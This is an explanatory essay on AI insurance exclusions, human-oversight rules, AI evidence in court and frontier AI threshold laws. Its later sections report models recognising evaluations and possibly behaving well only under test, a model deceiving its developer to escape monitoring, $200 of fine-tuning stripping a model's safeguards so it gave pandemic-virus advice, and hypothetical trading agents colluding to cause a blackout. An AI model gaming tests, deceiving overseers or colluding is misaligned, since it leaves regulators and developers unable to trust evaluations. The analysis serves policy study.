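For years, many businesses had "silent" cover for AI, meaning that their ordinary policies neither mentioned nor excluded it. In 2025, according to *The coverage gap*, AIG, Great American and WR Berkley asked American state regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from standard corporate liability policies. WR Berkley's proposed exclusion applied to "any actual or alleged use" of AI. AIG said it had no immediate plans to use its exclusion.

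In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard forms most American commercial insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three forms. The broadest excludes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation. Another excludes only personal and advertising injury, and the third excludes injury and damage from a company's products or completed work. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* reports that insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions across 49 states by the middle of the year. A filing lets an insurer use an exclusion, but Bloomberg Law describes the actual rollout as limited.

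Other insurers began to sell cover specifically for AI. Newsmax's *Who Covers AI Business Blunders?* (2026) describes Armilla, which tests a customer's models before insuring them and avoids covering AI used in medical diagnosis or mental health. Munich Re covers both developers and users, but only up to $50 million, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. That would pay 5% of the award in Weil's example. The head of another AI insurer, Testudo, said that the largest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover if anyone sold it.

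Some of the new policies also exclude "black-box" systems that the customer cannot explain. Read literally, such a clause could exclude any product built on a large language model. If a developer were held strictly liable for such a product, its insurer might then refuse to pay because nobody fully understands how the system works.

Insurers can tolerate uncertainty about individual customers if the losses are independent. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 hospitals, each with a 1% annual chance of a $1 million claim. If their accidents are unrelated, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year and will very rarely see more than 20. If all the hospitals use the same model and any fault would affect them all, the average is still ten claims a year, but there is a 1% chance of 1,000 claims in the same year. An executive at the broker Aon said the industry could absorb a $400 million or $500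 million loss at one company. He was more concerned about one widely used model causing losses at thousands of companies at once.

Companies that buy insurance have resisted the exclusions. Later in 2026, Marsh, the largest insurance broker, wrote to leading insurers that excluding AI would be a step backwards, and said it would advise clients to look elsewhere. Aon estimates that more than 90% of the AI risk that insurers cover is still "silent", meaning that policies neither expressly include nor exclude it. Much of the protection therefore depends on old wording that courts have yet to interpret.

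Some people in the industry want the American government to cover the largest losses. Victims would then be more likely to receive compensation, but developers could become less careful. A company that knew taxpayers would pay for everything above $50 billion would have no more financial reason to prevent a $10 trillion loss than a company that the loss would bankrupt, unless the government charged it a premium that rose with the risk.

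## Legal rules that require a person to understand the system

Legislators and courts have required a person who understands an AI system well enough to supervise it, explain its decisions or defend its output in court. An insurer that distrusts "black-box" systems can instead refuse to cover them. The legal rules work only if the person can tell a good output from a bad one. Several recent studies, most of them in medicine, have tested whether people can do this.

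### What the EU AI Act requires of an overseer

The European Union's AI Act treats some systems as high-risk because of their use, such as in hiring, lending or policing, or because they are part of a regulated product such as a medical device. Article 14 of the Act requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations.

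An overseer does not have to know why the system produced a particular output. A nurse supervising an emergency triage system could do much of the job by knowing that it performs badly with children, noticing when it starts to rank every patient as urgent, and switching it off. Overriding individual decisions demands more of the nurse, because that power is useful only if the nurse can tell which decisions are wrong.

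Stricter rules cover remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in security camera footage against a database. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. If each checker misses one false match in ten and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only one in 100. But a search through millions of faces tends to find close lookalikes, which may well fool both checkers.

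Developers do not have to comply with Article 14 yet. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains that the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems in 2026, partly because technical standards were late. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and lending, and from 2 August 2028 to regulated products. The amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex, exempts systems already on the market by then unless their design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A private employer could therefore buy a recruitment system in November 2027 and use it unchanged for years without Article 14 applying.

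### When a human check improves accuracy

A 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments on people working with AI. According to *RareLens* (2026), a study of an AI system for rare diseases, the meta-analysis found that a person and an AI together were on average less accurate than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to lose accuracy when the AI alone outperformed the person. The experiments predate today's models, but newer trials have produced similar results.

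The RareLens system successfully completed the whole task in 21.3% of cases when it worked alone. Doctors succeeded in 10.0% of cases with the system and 0.8% without it. The system therefore made doctors about twelve times as successful, but leaving the final answer to them more than halved the system's own success rate. To judge whether human involvement helps, a legislator must first decide whether to compare doctors using the system with doctors working alone or with the system working alone.

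Doctors using AI may do worse than AI alone because they ignore its good advice. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2026 trial in which 101 American generalists wrote treatment plans for cases based on questions that doctors had sent to specialists. Access to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 improved their plans, but the plans still scored below those of the leading models working alone. The generalists averaged fewer than two exchanges with GPT-5.4 per case and often left out its sound recommendations.

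Adding everything GPT-5.4 recommended to the doctors' plans would have produced higher scores than either the plans or the model's answers alone, so the doctors evidently knew things the model had missed. The scoring was also strict about omissions, so some of the doctors' shortfall may be due to brief answers rather than poor judgement.

Whether an overseer adds accuracy depends on how many errors she corrects and how many right answers she spoils. Suppose a system is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, and its overseer corrects half of its errors but also overturns 5% of its right answers. She fixes 50 cases and spoils 45, so 905 end up right. If a better version of the system gets 980 right, the same overseer fixes 10 and spoils 49, and only 941 end up right. In general, if *a* is the system's accuracy, *c* the share of errors she corrects and *s* the share of right answers she spoils, her work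 adds accuracy only when

c(1 − a) > s × a.

With these figures, she stops being useful once the system is correct about 91% of the time. But the formula counts every case equally. If she catches fatal errors and her own mistakes cause only short delays, the hospital should keep her.

### Automation bias

An overseer can also fail by agreeing with the system too readily. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate. Showing the clinicians visual explanations of the AI's output did not eliminate the effect. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), AI assistance helped doctors overall, but they sometimes gave up a correct diagnosis for a wrong suggestion.

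People are probably most at risk of deferring to bad AI advice outside their own field. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) reports that nine primary care doctors followed clinical guidelines 50.5% of the time alone and 70.0% after reviewing AI advice. On specialist cases, their score doubled from 30.2% to 60.4%. They left their original plans unchanged in only 7.5% of those cases, compared with 22.1% of familiar ones. They made few harmful changes, and one doctor rejected a recommendation to start thyroid medication before a confirmatory test. Deference looks wise when the advice is good, but a doctor who changes almost every plan in an unfamiliar field has little protection against bad advice.

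Trust can also grow with use. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced software that detects blood clots in the lungs. At first the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the software flagged, but by the second year they rejected 12%. They may have learned that the software was usually right, or they may have stopped looking as hard.

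When radiologists diagnosed a clot against the software's advice, in 54% of follow-up scans within 30 days the radiologist and the software agreed that there was no clot. The first diagnosis may have been wrong, or treatment may have dissolved the clot, and the scans do not show which. Patient deaths did not change, even though each radiologist was reading nearly twice as many scans a month.

One way to reduce automation bias is to record the person's judgement before showing them the machine's. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reanalyses experiments, including one in which 21 endoscopists classified 504 bowel lesions, first without AI advice and then with it at least two weeks later. It reports that combining independent human and AI judgements improves accuracy. A hospital could apply this by sending a case to a second doctor whenever the first doctor's recorded diagnosis differs from the system's.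 The extra work would be manageable only if the first doctor and the system usually agreed.

### Testing overseers, and other reasons to have them

A regulator can check compliance on paper or measure whether oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes methods ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments. With a checklist, the regulator would confirm that the hospital has a trained nurse and a stop button. In an experiment, the regulator could plant known errors among the system's outputs, then count how many errors the nurse catches and how many correct outputs she overturns. Both counts are needed to tell whether she improves accuracy.

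Legislators often see that an algorithm lacks some ability and add a person who has it, without asking how the two will work together. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, call this mistake the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at".

There are reasons besides accuracy to keep a person involved. Someone refused asylum may want a hearing from an official who can be moved by an unusual story, even if the official makes slightly more mistakes. A person can also notice that a system is doing something outside its purpose and stop it without understanding why it is doing so. *Beyond the Iudex Threshold* (Albert and Brown, 2024) makes a case for this role, presenting human oversight as a conscience for machines whose "judgments" go beyond their programming.

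A named overseer also gives the law somebody to hold responsible, but this can be unfair. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. A nurse with ten seconds for each decision might be in that position. If lawmakers want her there for accountability, they should give her the time and authority to act. In August 2026, Colorado's attorney general published draft rules to define "meaningful human review", according to the legal blog Byte Back (2026).

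### True explanations and plausible ones

Article 86 of the AI Act also gives some people a right to an explanation. They can ask the organisation that used a high-risk system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers all the uses in Annex III except critical infrastructure.

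The 2026 amendments did not postpone Article 86. But the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk apply only from December 2027, so a company could argue that nobody can use the right before then.

European data protection law may already require an explanation of automated decisions. Lawyers long disputed this, and an article from the research programme AlgoSoc contrasts the law's ambiguity with the clearer wording of the AI Act. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The EU's Court of Justice held that she was entitled to learn the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complicated formula would not be enough.

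A plausible explanation of a system's decision may be false. Suppose a bank's system refuses a loan, and the bank tells the applicant that her credit history is too short. The bank can test this by rerunning the application with a longer history and everything else unchanged. If the system still refuses her, but accepts her when the bank changes only her postcode, the explanation was wrong. Neither the bank nor the applicant has to understand the system's internal calculations to find this out.

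Asking a language model why it made a decision is a poorer test, because the reason it gives, like its written reasoning, may not have affected the decision. Changing the inputs can also give confusing results. When Wu and colleagues changed medical case details that specialists had judged irrelevant to the correct advice, every model performed worse. If an applicant's middle name can change the outcome, no short list of reasons will describe the decision accurately.

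People also give reasons that are not their real ones. An official may decide on instinct and find a justification afterwards, and courts generally review the justification without investigating what the official was thinking. Reviewing the stated reason is often enough for AI too. If a bank's stated rule is lawful and the bank treats every applicant as that rule requires, a refused applicant has little to complain about. But if she suspects discrimination, the real cause matters, because the stated reason may hide an unlawful one.

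The consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. This standard is sensible but may conflict with the demand for clarity. If a system weighs 2,000 facts about an applicant, a complete account will be too long to use, and a short one will leave out most of the reasons. Telling the applicant which realistic changes would have reversed the decision is a reasonable compromise, although it will not show whether the system should have relied on those facts.

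### Daubert and proposed Rule 707

American courts already have a way to assess expertise that judges do not share. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a case about whether a morning-sickness drug caused birth defects, the Supreme Court told federal judges to screen scientific evidence for reliability. It suggested five factors:

- whether people can test the method, and have done so
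- whether other specialists have reviewed it and journals have published it
- its known or potential error rate
- whether standards control how people use it
- whether the relevant scientists generally accept it

Judges apply the factors flexibly, and a method can pass without satisfying all five. Federal Rule of Evidence 702 also requires the side calling an expert to show that the testimony is probably based on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. Neither test requires the judge to understand why a method works.

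Rule 702 sets reliability standards only for witnesses who testify as experts. An expert who relies on an AI system has to defend it, but a technician who typed in a question and printed the answer may know nothing about the system's reliability. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which proposes changes to the federal rules, drafted Rule 707 to apply the same standards when a party offers AI output without an expert.

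The American Bar Association considers the rule redundant because existing rules on experts already cover sophisticated computer analysis, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). Other critics feared that the rule would encourage lawyers to offer AI evidence without an expert. The law professor Andrea Roth replied that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*.

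In May 2026 the committee rewrote the rule but did not advance it, and decided to have specialists in AI and law examine it at its autumn meeting. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) said that month that any version was more than three years from taking effect. Under the new draft, a party would ordinarily have to call an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, though a judge could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances.

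The committee's draft note also says that judges should usually exclude the output of systems that nobody can explain. An expert could overcome this problem by describing how developers trained the system and presenting studies that establish a low error rate, so the note accepts verification in place of understanding.

### A proof nobody understands, offered in court

Suppose a patient dies of an overdose from an infusion pump, and the family sues the manufacturer. The manufacturer offers an AI-written proof that the pump's software can never order a dose above 5 millilitres an hour. The proof is 400,000 lines of Lean code, and no one can explain in ordinary terms why it works.

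The company has to show that Lean's check is reliable, but not that the model that wrote the proof is. The *Daubert* factors mostly favour the company on this point. The family's expert can run the check again, with a different kernel if she distrusts the first. She can also list the axioms the proof uses and confirm that it does not use Lean's command for skipping a step. Specialists have studied the method and widely accept it. Nobody has peer-reviewed the argument, but that matters less when anyone can repeat the check.

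The serious dispute would be whether the theorem describes the pump. The theorem's statement might be only 60 lines long, and an engineer could explain those lines under cross-examination without having read the proof. The family's lawyer would ask whether the company proved the theorem for the version of the software in this pump, and whether the statement covers a sensor that sends a false reading. The statement would not cover a valve that stuck open after the software ordered the right dose.

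If a qualified expert explains the statement, the judge could admit the proof as evidence that this software, as described, never orders an excessive dose. She should not let the company present it as proof that the pump did not cause the death. The jury would also need to hear that a correct proof can still leave out the cause of the accident.

A different kind of AI evidence would be harder to admit. Imagine that the company also offers a system's conclusion that a nurse probably entered the wrong dose. Nobody can explain how the system reached this conclusion, but it correctly identified the cause of 970 out of 1,000 earlier accidents. Its error rate was 3% overall but could be much higher for accidents involving faulty software. If there were only five of those, the system could have got them all wrong and still achieved the same score. The judge should ask for results from accidents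 like this one, and exclude the conclusion if there are too few to support it.

### Experts whom judges have never been able to follow

Judges have long decided cases about ships, medicines and engines, usually without being able to design or repair them. On one view, the law can therefore treat a very capable AI system as another expert and govern it as it governs surgeons and engineers. The comparison is strong, but several of the legal arrangements for human experts depend on other people in the same field.

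Opposing experts are the clearest example. A judge who cannot follow one engineer's calculations can hear another engineer criticise them. The critic can be less talented, since an average engineer can find a brilliant one's arithmetical mistake. If no engineer can understand an AI system's work, another AI system might criticise it, as in the debate experiments, provided the second system is better than the judge at recognising wrong answers.

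Cross-examination is harder to replace. A lawyer can question a language model, but its answers may not reveal how it reached the original result. A human expert also risks losing a licence or being convicted of perjury, while a model faces neither penalty. The company that supplies the model does have something to lose, so courts can still question its staff about training, testing and known faults.

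Professional standards depend even more on peers' opinions. In England, under *Bolam v. Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion supports what she did. *Bolitho v. City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997) allows a judge to reject that opinion if it has no logical basis. A doctor who follows an AI system's unusual but correct advice may have no such body of opinion to support her. She is safer in court if she ignores the advice and follows accepted practice, even if her patients do worse.

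Trial results can eventually change what the medical profession accepts. If patients treated on the system's advice survive more often in a well-run trial, doctors can adopt the treatment before they understand it, as they did with aspirin. Trials are much less helpful for a treatment whose effects take 20 years to appear, or for a decision that a hospital makes only once.

AI systems could take over some of the peers' work. Wu and colleagues had leading models review or combine one another's medical advice. The resulting advice was sometimes better than the best single model's, but the gains depended on a strong model as the final reviewer, and badly chosen arrangements made the advice worse. Groups of models from different companies did better than models reviewing their own work, probably because different companies' models made partly different mistakes. A court should therefore give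 less weight to agreement among five copies of one model than among five separately developed systems. But even separate systems may have learned the same error from the same textbooks, as doctors sometimes do.

Courts rely less on the judgment of peers when they enforce fiduciary duties. A trustee or lawyer must put the client's interests first, and a judge can often detect a breach by finding out who was paid. The same approach works for a company whose AI system gives financial advice. If the system recommends a fund to 60% of customers when the fund pays the company commission, but to only 20% when testers remove the commission from its data, the court has evidence of disloyalty without having to understand the recommendations. Another AI system could run thousands of such tests. The tests would not show whether honest advice was also competent, which peers would still have to judge.

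Courts defer to government agencies on technical questions because the agency's specialists have examined the evidence and the agency has given reasons. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983), the Supreme Court said that judges should be especially deferential when an agency makes predictions within its expertise at the frontiers of science. *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) ended the practice of deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes, but judges still give weight to their technical findings. If a nuclear regulator approved a reactor on the advice of an AI system that none of its staff could assess, a court that deferred to the regulator would in effect be trusting the system's supplier.

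The regulator could use other AI systems to check the advice, and its staff could test those checkers on old reactor designs with known faults. The checkers' record would justify some confidence in their assessments of similar designs. If no engineer knew how to assess a type of reactor, the staff would have no known faults to test the checkers on. They would have to ask for a formal proof of particular safety properties, approve a small prototype first, or refuse permission until they knew more.

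## Rules that apply before harm occurs: thresholds, audits and bans

A nuclear regulator can withhold permission until it knows more, because nobody may build a reactor without it. But most new technologies spread while governments are still learning about them. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that a technology is easiest to change when it is new, but nobody knows then what harm it will do. By the time people find out, whole industries depend on it and change is slow and expensive. Policy researchers call this the Collingridge dilemma. One of his examples is a British Royal Commission of the 1900s, which thought the most serious problem with motor cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads.

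The dilemma applies to some AI systems more than others. A company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it within hours, which no carmaker could do with its cars, but a company that publishes a model's weights can never get all the copies back. *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, by Arbel, Tokson and Lin, describes an experiment in which researchers spent about $200 on further training to remove the safeguards from a Meta model that had cost an estimated $5 million to train. The model then gave advice on recreating a pandemic virus, which it had previously refused to do.

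Because predictions so often fail, Collingridge advised societies to prefer decisions they can easily correct later. Threshold rules partly fit this advice because they require developers to look for dangers before release and report any they missed. Bans and pauses stop the work until someone can show it is safe.

### How a threshold rule works

Britain's Reservoirs Act 1975 is a simple example of a threshold rule. As first passed, it required an independent engineer to inspect any reservoir holding more than 25,000 cubic metres of water above ground level. The owner had to carry out the safety work the engineer recommended, and a public authority could prosecute an owner who refused. The rule had a trigger (the volume), a test (the inspection), a duty (the repairs) and an enforcer (the authority). Volume was an imperfect measure of danger, because a small reservoir above a village can threaten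 more people than a large one on an empty moor.

In AI law, a capability threshold is a level of ability, or a stand-in such as training compute, at which extra duties begin. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Ability would be the better trigger, but nobody can measure a model's ability before the model exists. A developer can estimate compute months ahead because it has to plan how many chips to use and for how long.

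For a large language model, a common estimate is

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where C is the compute, N is the number of weights the model uses for each token and D is the number of tokens in the training text. Two of the six operations go into predicting each token, and the other four into working out how to adjust the weights. If a company in Lyon trains a model with 100 billion weights on 30 trillion tokens, the total is 6 × 10^11 × 3 × 10^13, or 1.8 × 10^25 operations.

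### The Lyon model under EU law

The EU AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task and are built into other companies' products. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk", which broadly means that their capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models and could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, so the presumption covers the Lyon model.

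The company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. It can argue that its model is an exception, but it must supply the evidence. The Commission can also apply the rules to a model below the threshold after considering, for example, how many people use it and what tools it can operate.

The company must then evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Companies can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice from July 2025. Those that sign its safety chapter must examine four dangers: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They must also look for other dangers.

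Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test the model or appoint experts to test it, and require the company to restrict or withdraw the model. It can also fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If the Lyon company had a turnover of €4 billion, the maximum fine would be €120 million. For models on the market before August 2025, companies have until August 2027 to comply.

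The company doesn't need the Commission's approval to release its model, though it would need approval for a new medicine. It judges for itself whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and the Commission may discover a mistake only after millions of people have started using the model.

### California, New York and Illinois

American federal law has no equivalent, but three states have passed frontier AI laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes them as using the same template.

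| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger (operations) | 10^25 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Main duty | Evaluate the model and reduce systemic risks | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | Without undue delay | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
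| Annual independent audit | No | No | No | From 2028 |
| Highest penalty | 3% of turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| In force | August 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |

The heaviest state duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The Lyon model falls below the American compute threshold, but a successor with 300 billion weights trained on 60 trillion tokens would just exceed it, at 1.08 × 10^26 operations. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* points out that the state laws apply to any developer whose models people in those states can use, so moving the company abroad would not exempt it.

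In the framework, the company must explain how it will assess and reduce catastrophic risk. California defines this as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The law must also list the type of incident, such as a cyberattack carried out without meaningful human supervision or a model evading its developer's control. The rule applies before harm occurs, but like negligence law, it depends on someone foreseeing the harm.

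One strength of these laws is that they also cover how developers use unreleased models. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), an Illinois framework must address risks from internal use. This matters if a company's own engineers are the first to give a new model access to powerful tools.

California and New York have no clear way to check that developers follow their own frameworks, according to the law firm Akerman. Illinois's SB 315, signed on 6 July 2026, is the first state law to require an independent audit. Akerman compares the law to securities regulation, which makes companies disclose their risks but doesn't forbid risky investments. The auditor checks only whether the developer followed its framework. A developer whose framework promises only tests for biological and cyber risks can pass by running them, even if nobody looked for other risks.

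State legislators are also unsure how to keep auditors independent. In Keith (2026), *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, the Utah legislator Doug Fiefia worries about conflicts of interest when companies choose and pay their own auditors. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, says lawmakers first have to define what an audit would measure. AI auditors have no equivalent of the detailed accounting standards that financial auditors check accounts against.

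The state penalties are small for the companies they cover. A $3 million penalty is 0.6% of revenue for a developer earning $500 million and 0.015% for one earning $20 billion. The EU could fine the larger company up to $600 million. However, state penalties could add up if a company breaks the law several times, and a finding that it ignored its own safety framework could help a plaintiff prove negligence.

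### The position in December 2026

No federal statute overrides the state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) lists the attempts to override them so far: an executive order, a legislative framework and a proposed agency statement. The White House has also lobbied against individual bills. In February it called a Utah bill with the same thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but did not pass the state senate.

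In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would also use 10^26 operations as its threshold. The version introduced in July would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, audits and incident reports. In November one of its two sponsors, Lori Trahan, proposed allowing state laws that are more protective. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports an industry estimate that overriding state AI laws would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. Most of that would be extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and the estimate depends on the trade group's own assumptions.

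Another proposal, the SAFE AI Act, exists only as an outline. It would require safety frameworks and incident reports, impose civil penalties, and create emergency powers to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Those powers would go beyond anything in the three state laws, because an official could act without first proving that the company had broken a promise.

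Democrats will control both chambers from January, and AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports no consensus yet on what a final law should contain. Keith reports on a panel where none of the three speakers expected comprehensive federal legislation within a year.

### Why compute is a poor measure of ability

DeepSeek's R1 is a capable model that falls below the compute thresholds. Its base model uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU trigger and a thirtieth of the American one. The later reinforcement learning added comparatively little. When R1 appeared in January 2025, DeepSeek reported that it performed about as well as OpenAI's o1, then one of the best reasoning models. The Commission could still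 classify such a model as a systemic risk by individual decision, but the state laws include no similar power over models below their thresholds.

Better training methods also make any fixed compute threshold less useful. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. After about 27 months at that rate, a developer could match today's 10^26-operation models with 10^25 operations. As chips improve, the same threshold will also cover more models, many of which may be ordinary by the standards of the time. Crowell & Moring cites projections that the number of models above 10^26 operations will rise from a handful to about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

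Training compute also leaves out what happens when people use the model. The 10,000 agents that OpenAI set to work on the Navier–Stokes problem used a great deal of computing after training had finished. With enough copies and good software, a model just below a threshold may do more than a single copy of a model above it.

Despite these faults, compute is a sensible first filter. It is simple to calculate, hard to dispute and available before training begins. It also spares a university department with a small model most of the paperwork. It becomes a problem when legislators treat it as a measure of danger and provide no other way to bring a model within the rules.

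### What tests can miss

Suppose the Lyon company tests its model for the four dangers in the EU code and finds nothing alarming. Three months later, electricity traders build bidding agents on it. Each agent learns on its own that withholding small amounts of supply at the same moments as the others raises prices, and one evening they together withhold enough to cause a blackout that costs €200 million. The company's tests were sound for what they covered, but nobody had tested several copies of the model together in an electricity market.

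Developers have often learned about a model's abilities after its release. Arbel and colleagues mention that people discovered after ChatGPT's release that it could play chess well and read badly scrambled text, although its developers had trained it as a language model. Those discoveries were harmless, but a dangerous ability could be discovered the same way. Users are more likely than testers to find it, since there are far more of them and they try stranger things.

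Even a tester looking for the right ability may fail to find it, because results depend on the number of attempts and the software used with the model. A negative result is therefore weak evidence that a determined customer won't find the ability next year.

Tests can also become too easy, as METR's time-horizon tasks have for the leading systems. If a rule imposed a duty at a 40-hour horizon, regulators could not apply it using tasks that measure reliably only up to 16 hours.

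A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) examined whether models could distinguish transcripts of tests from those of ordinary use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 92% for a group of people. Recognising a test does not prove that a model would change its behaviour, and the models studied were from early 2025.

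Regulators have already dealt with products that behave differently when tested. Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. The company's engineers had programmed this behaviour, so investigators could look for the code and the people responsible. A language model could learn similar behaviour in training without anyone intending it, and there might be no identifiable piece of code to find.

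A model that recognises when it is being tested can greatly weaken a safety estimate. If a model causes no harm in 1,000 realistic tests, a statistician can say with 95% confidence that its rate of harm is below about 0.3%. But if the model recognises 800 of them as tests and behaves well for that reason, only 200 are informative, and the limit rises to about 1.5%. The tester usually doesn't know how many tests the model recognised, and so can't calculate the true limit. "It's getting harder to understand why they're doing what they're doing," Nat Purser, who works for an institute that supports compulsory audits, told AP.

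### Repairing threshold rules

Open-ended testing can find some dangers that no list contains. A regulator could give outside testers two months, full access and no fixed questions, and pay them more for faults that the developer had missed. An economist among them might have tried the Lyon model in a simulated electricity market. But the search has no clear stopping point, and a company cannot prove that it has searched enough.

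Incident reports help with dangers that testers overlook. After the blackout, a prompt report would let a regulator warn other traders and developers before the same thing happened elsewhere. California's definition of a reportable incident includes some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, except in tests designed to provoke such behaviour. However, a developer can only report deception it notices, so successful deception may go unreported.

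Reporting works best when small failures come before large ones, which Weil's proposal for punitive damages also requires. It also works better when the law defines incidents broadly. A blackout costing €200 million is well below California's $1 billion threshold for catastrophic risk, but regulators elsewhere would learn a lot from it.

Legislatures can let officials update the rules without a new law, as the EU does by allowing the European Commission to change the 10^25 threshold as technology develops. In California, the Department of Technology will recommend changes to the state's definitions every year from 2027, but legislators have to adopt them. The European method is quicker, but the Californian one leaves more of the decision with elected politicians. Both require technical staff who can tell when a threshold is out of date, and Scherer doubted that regulators could compete with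 industry salaries.

A fourth repair is to station outside evaluators inside the company, where they can see unreleased models, read internal logs and ask engineers about strange results. They are more likely to learn about surprises than annual auditors are, though they may come to share the blind spots of the people they work with. The American nuclear regulator keeps resident inspectors at power plants and, partly for this reason, limits how long each can stay at one site. An AI regulator could do the same if it had enough inspectors.

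### The assumption that risk can be measured

Several legal scholars think there is a more basic problem than badly chosen tests. In *The Developing Law of AI*, Kaminski (2023) argues that AI law has mostly become risk regulation, in which officials measure risks, reduce them and accept what remains in exchange for the technology's benefits. This approach suits harms that affect many people a little and are hard to trace to one cause. But it assumes that society will use the technology and that developers can fix its faults.

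In Kaminski's account, officials who use risk regulation tend to neglect harms they cannot count, such as damage to dignity or democracy. An agency buying facial recognition is more likely to reduce the rate of false matches than to ask what constant surveillance does to a city. Officials may also overlook dangers that nobody has thought of. Her example is a group of nuclear regulators who assumed that buried waste would stay in place and treated the risk as zero, although they knew they could not be sure. The rock turned out to have cracks through which water could carry plutonium.

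In "Algorithmic Black Swans" (2024), Noam Kolt argues that developers have little reason to guard against widespread harm to society because others bear most of it, and that lawmakers have concentrated on more immediate problems. He proposes "algorithmic preparedness", in which governments plan for black swans (rare events with extreme consequences) before they have good estimates of how likely these events are, much as they might prepare for a pandemic.

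The frontier laws avoid part of this criticism because they cover catastrophes and do not require a regulator to calculate a probability before a company must act. But California's definition limits catastrophic risk to foreseeable events of listed kinds, which excludes some of the surprises that most worry Kaminski and Kolt.

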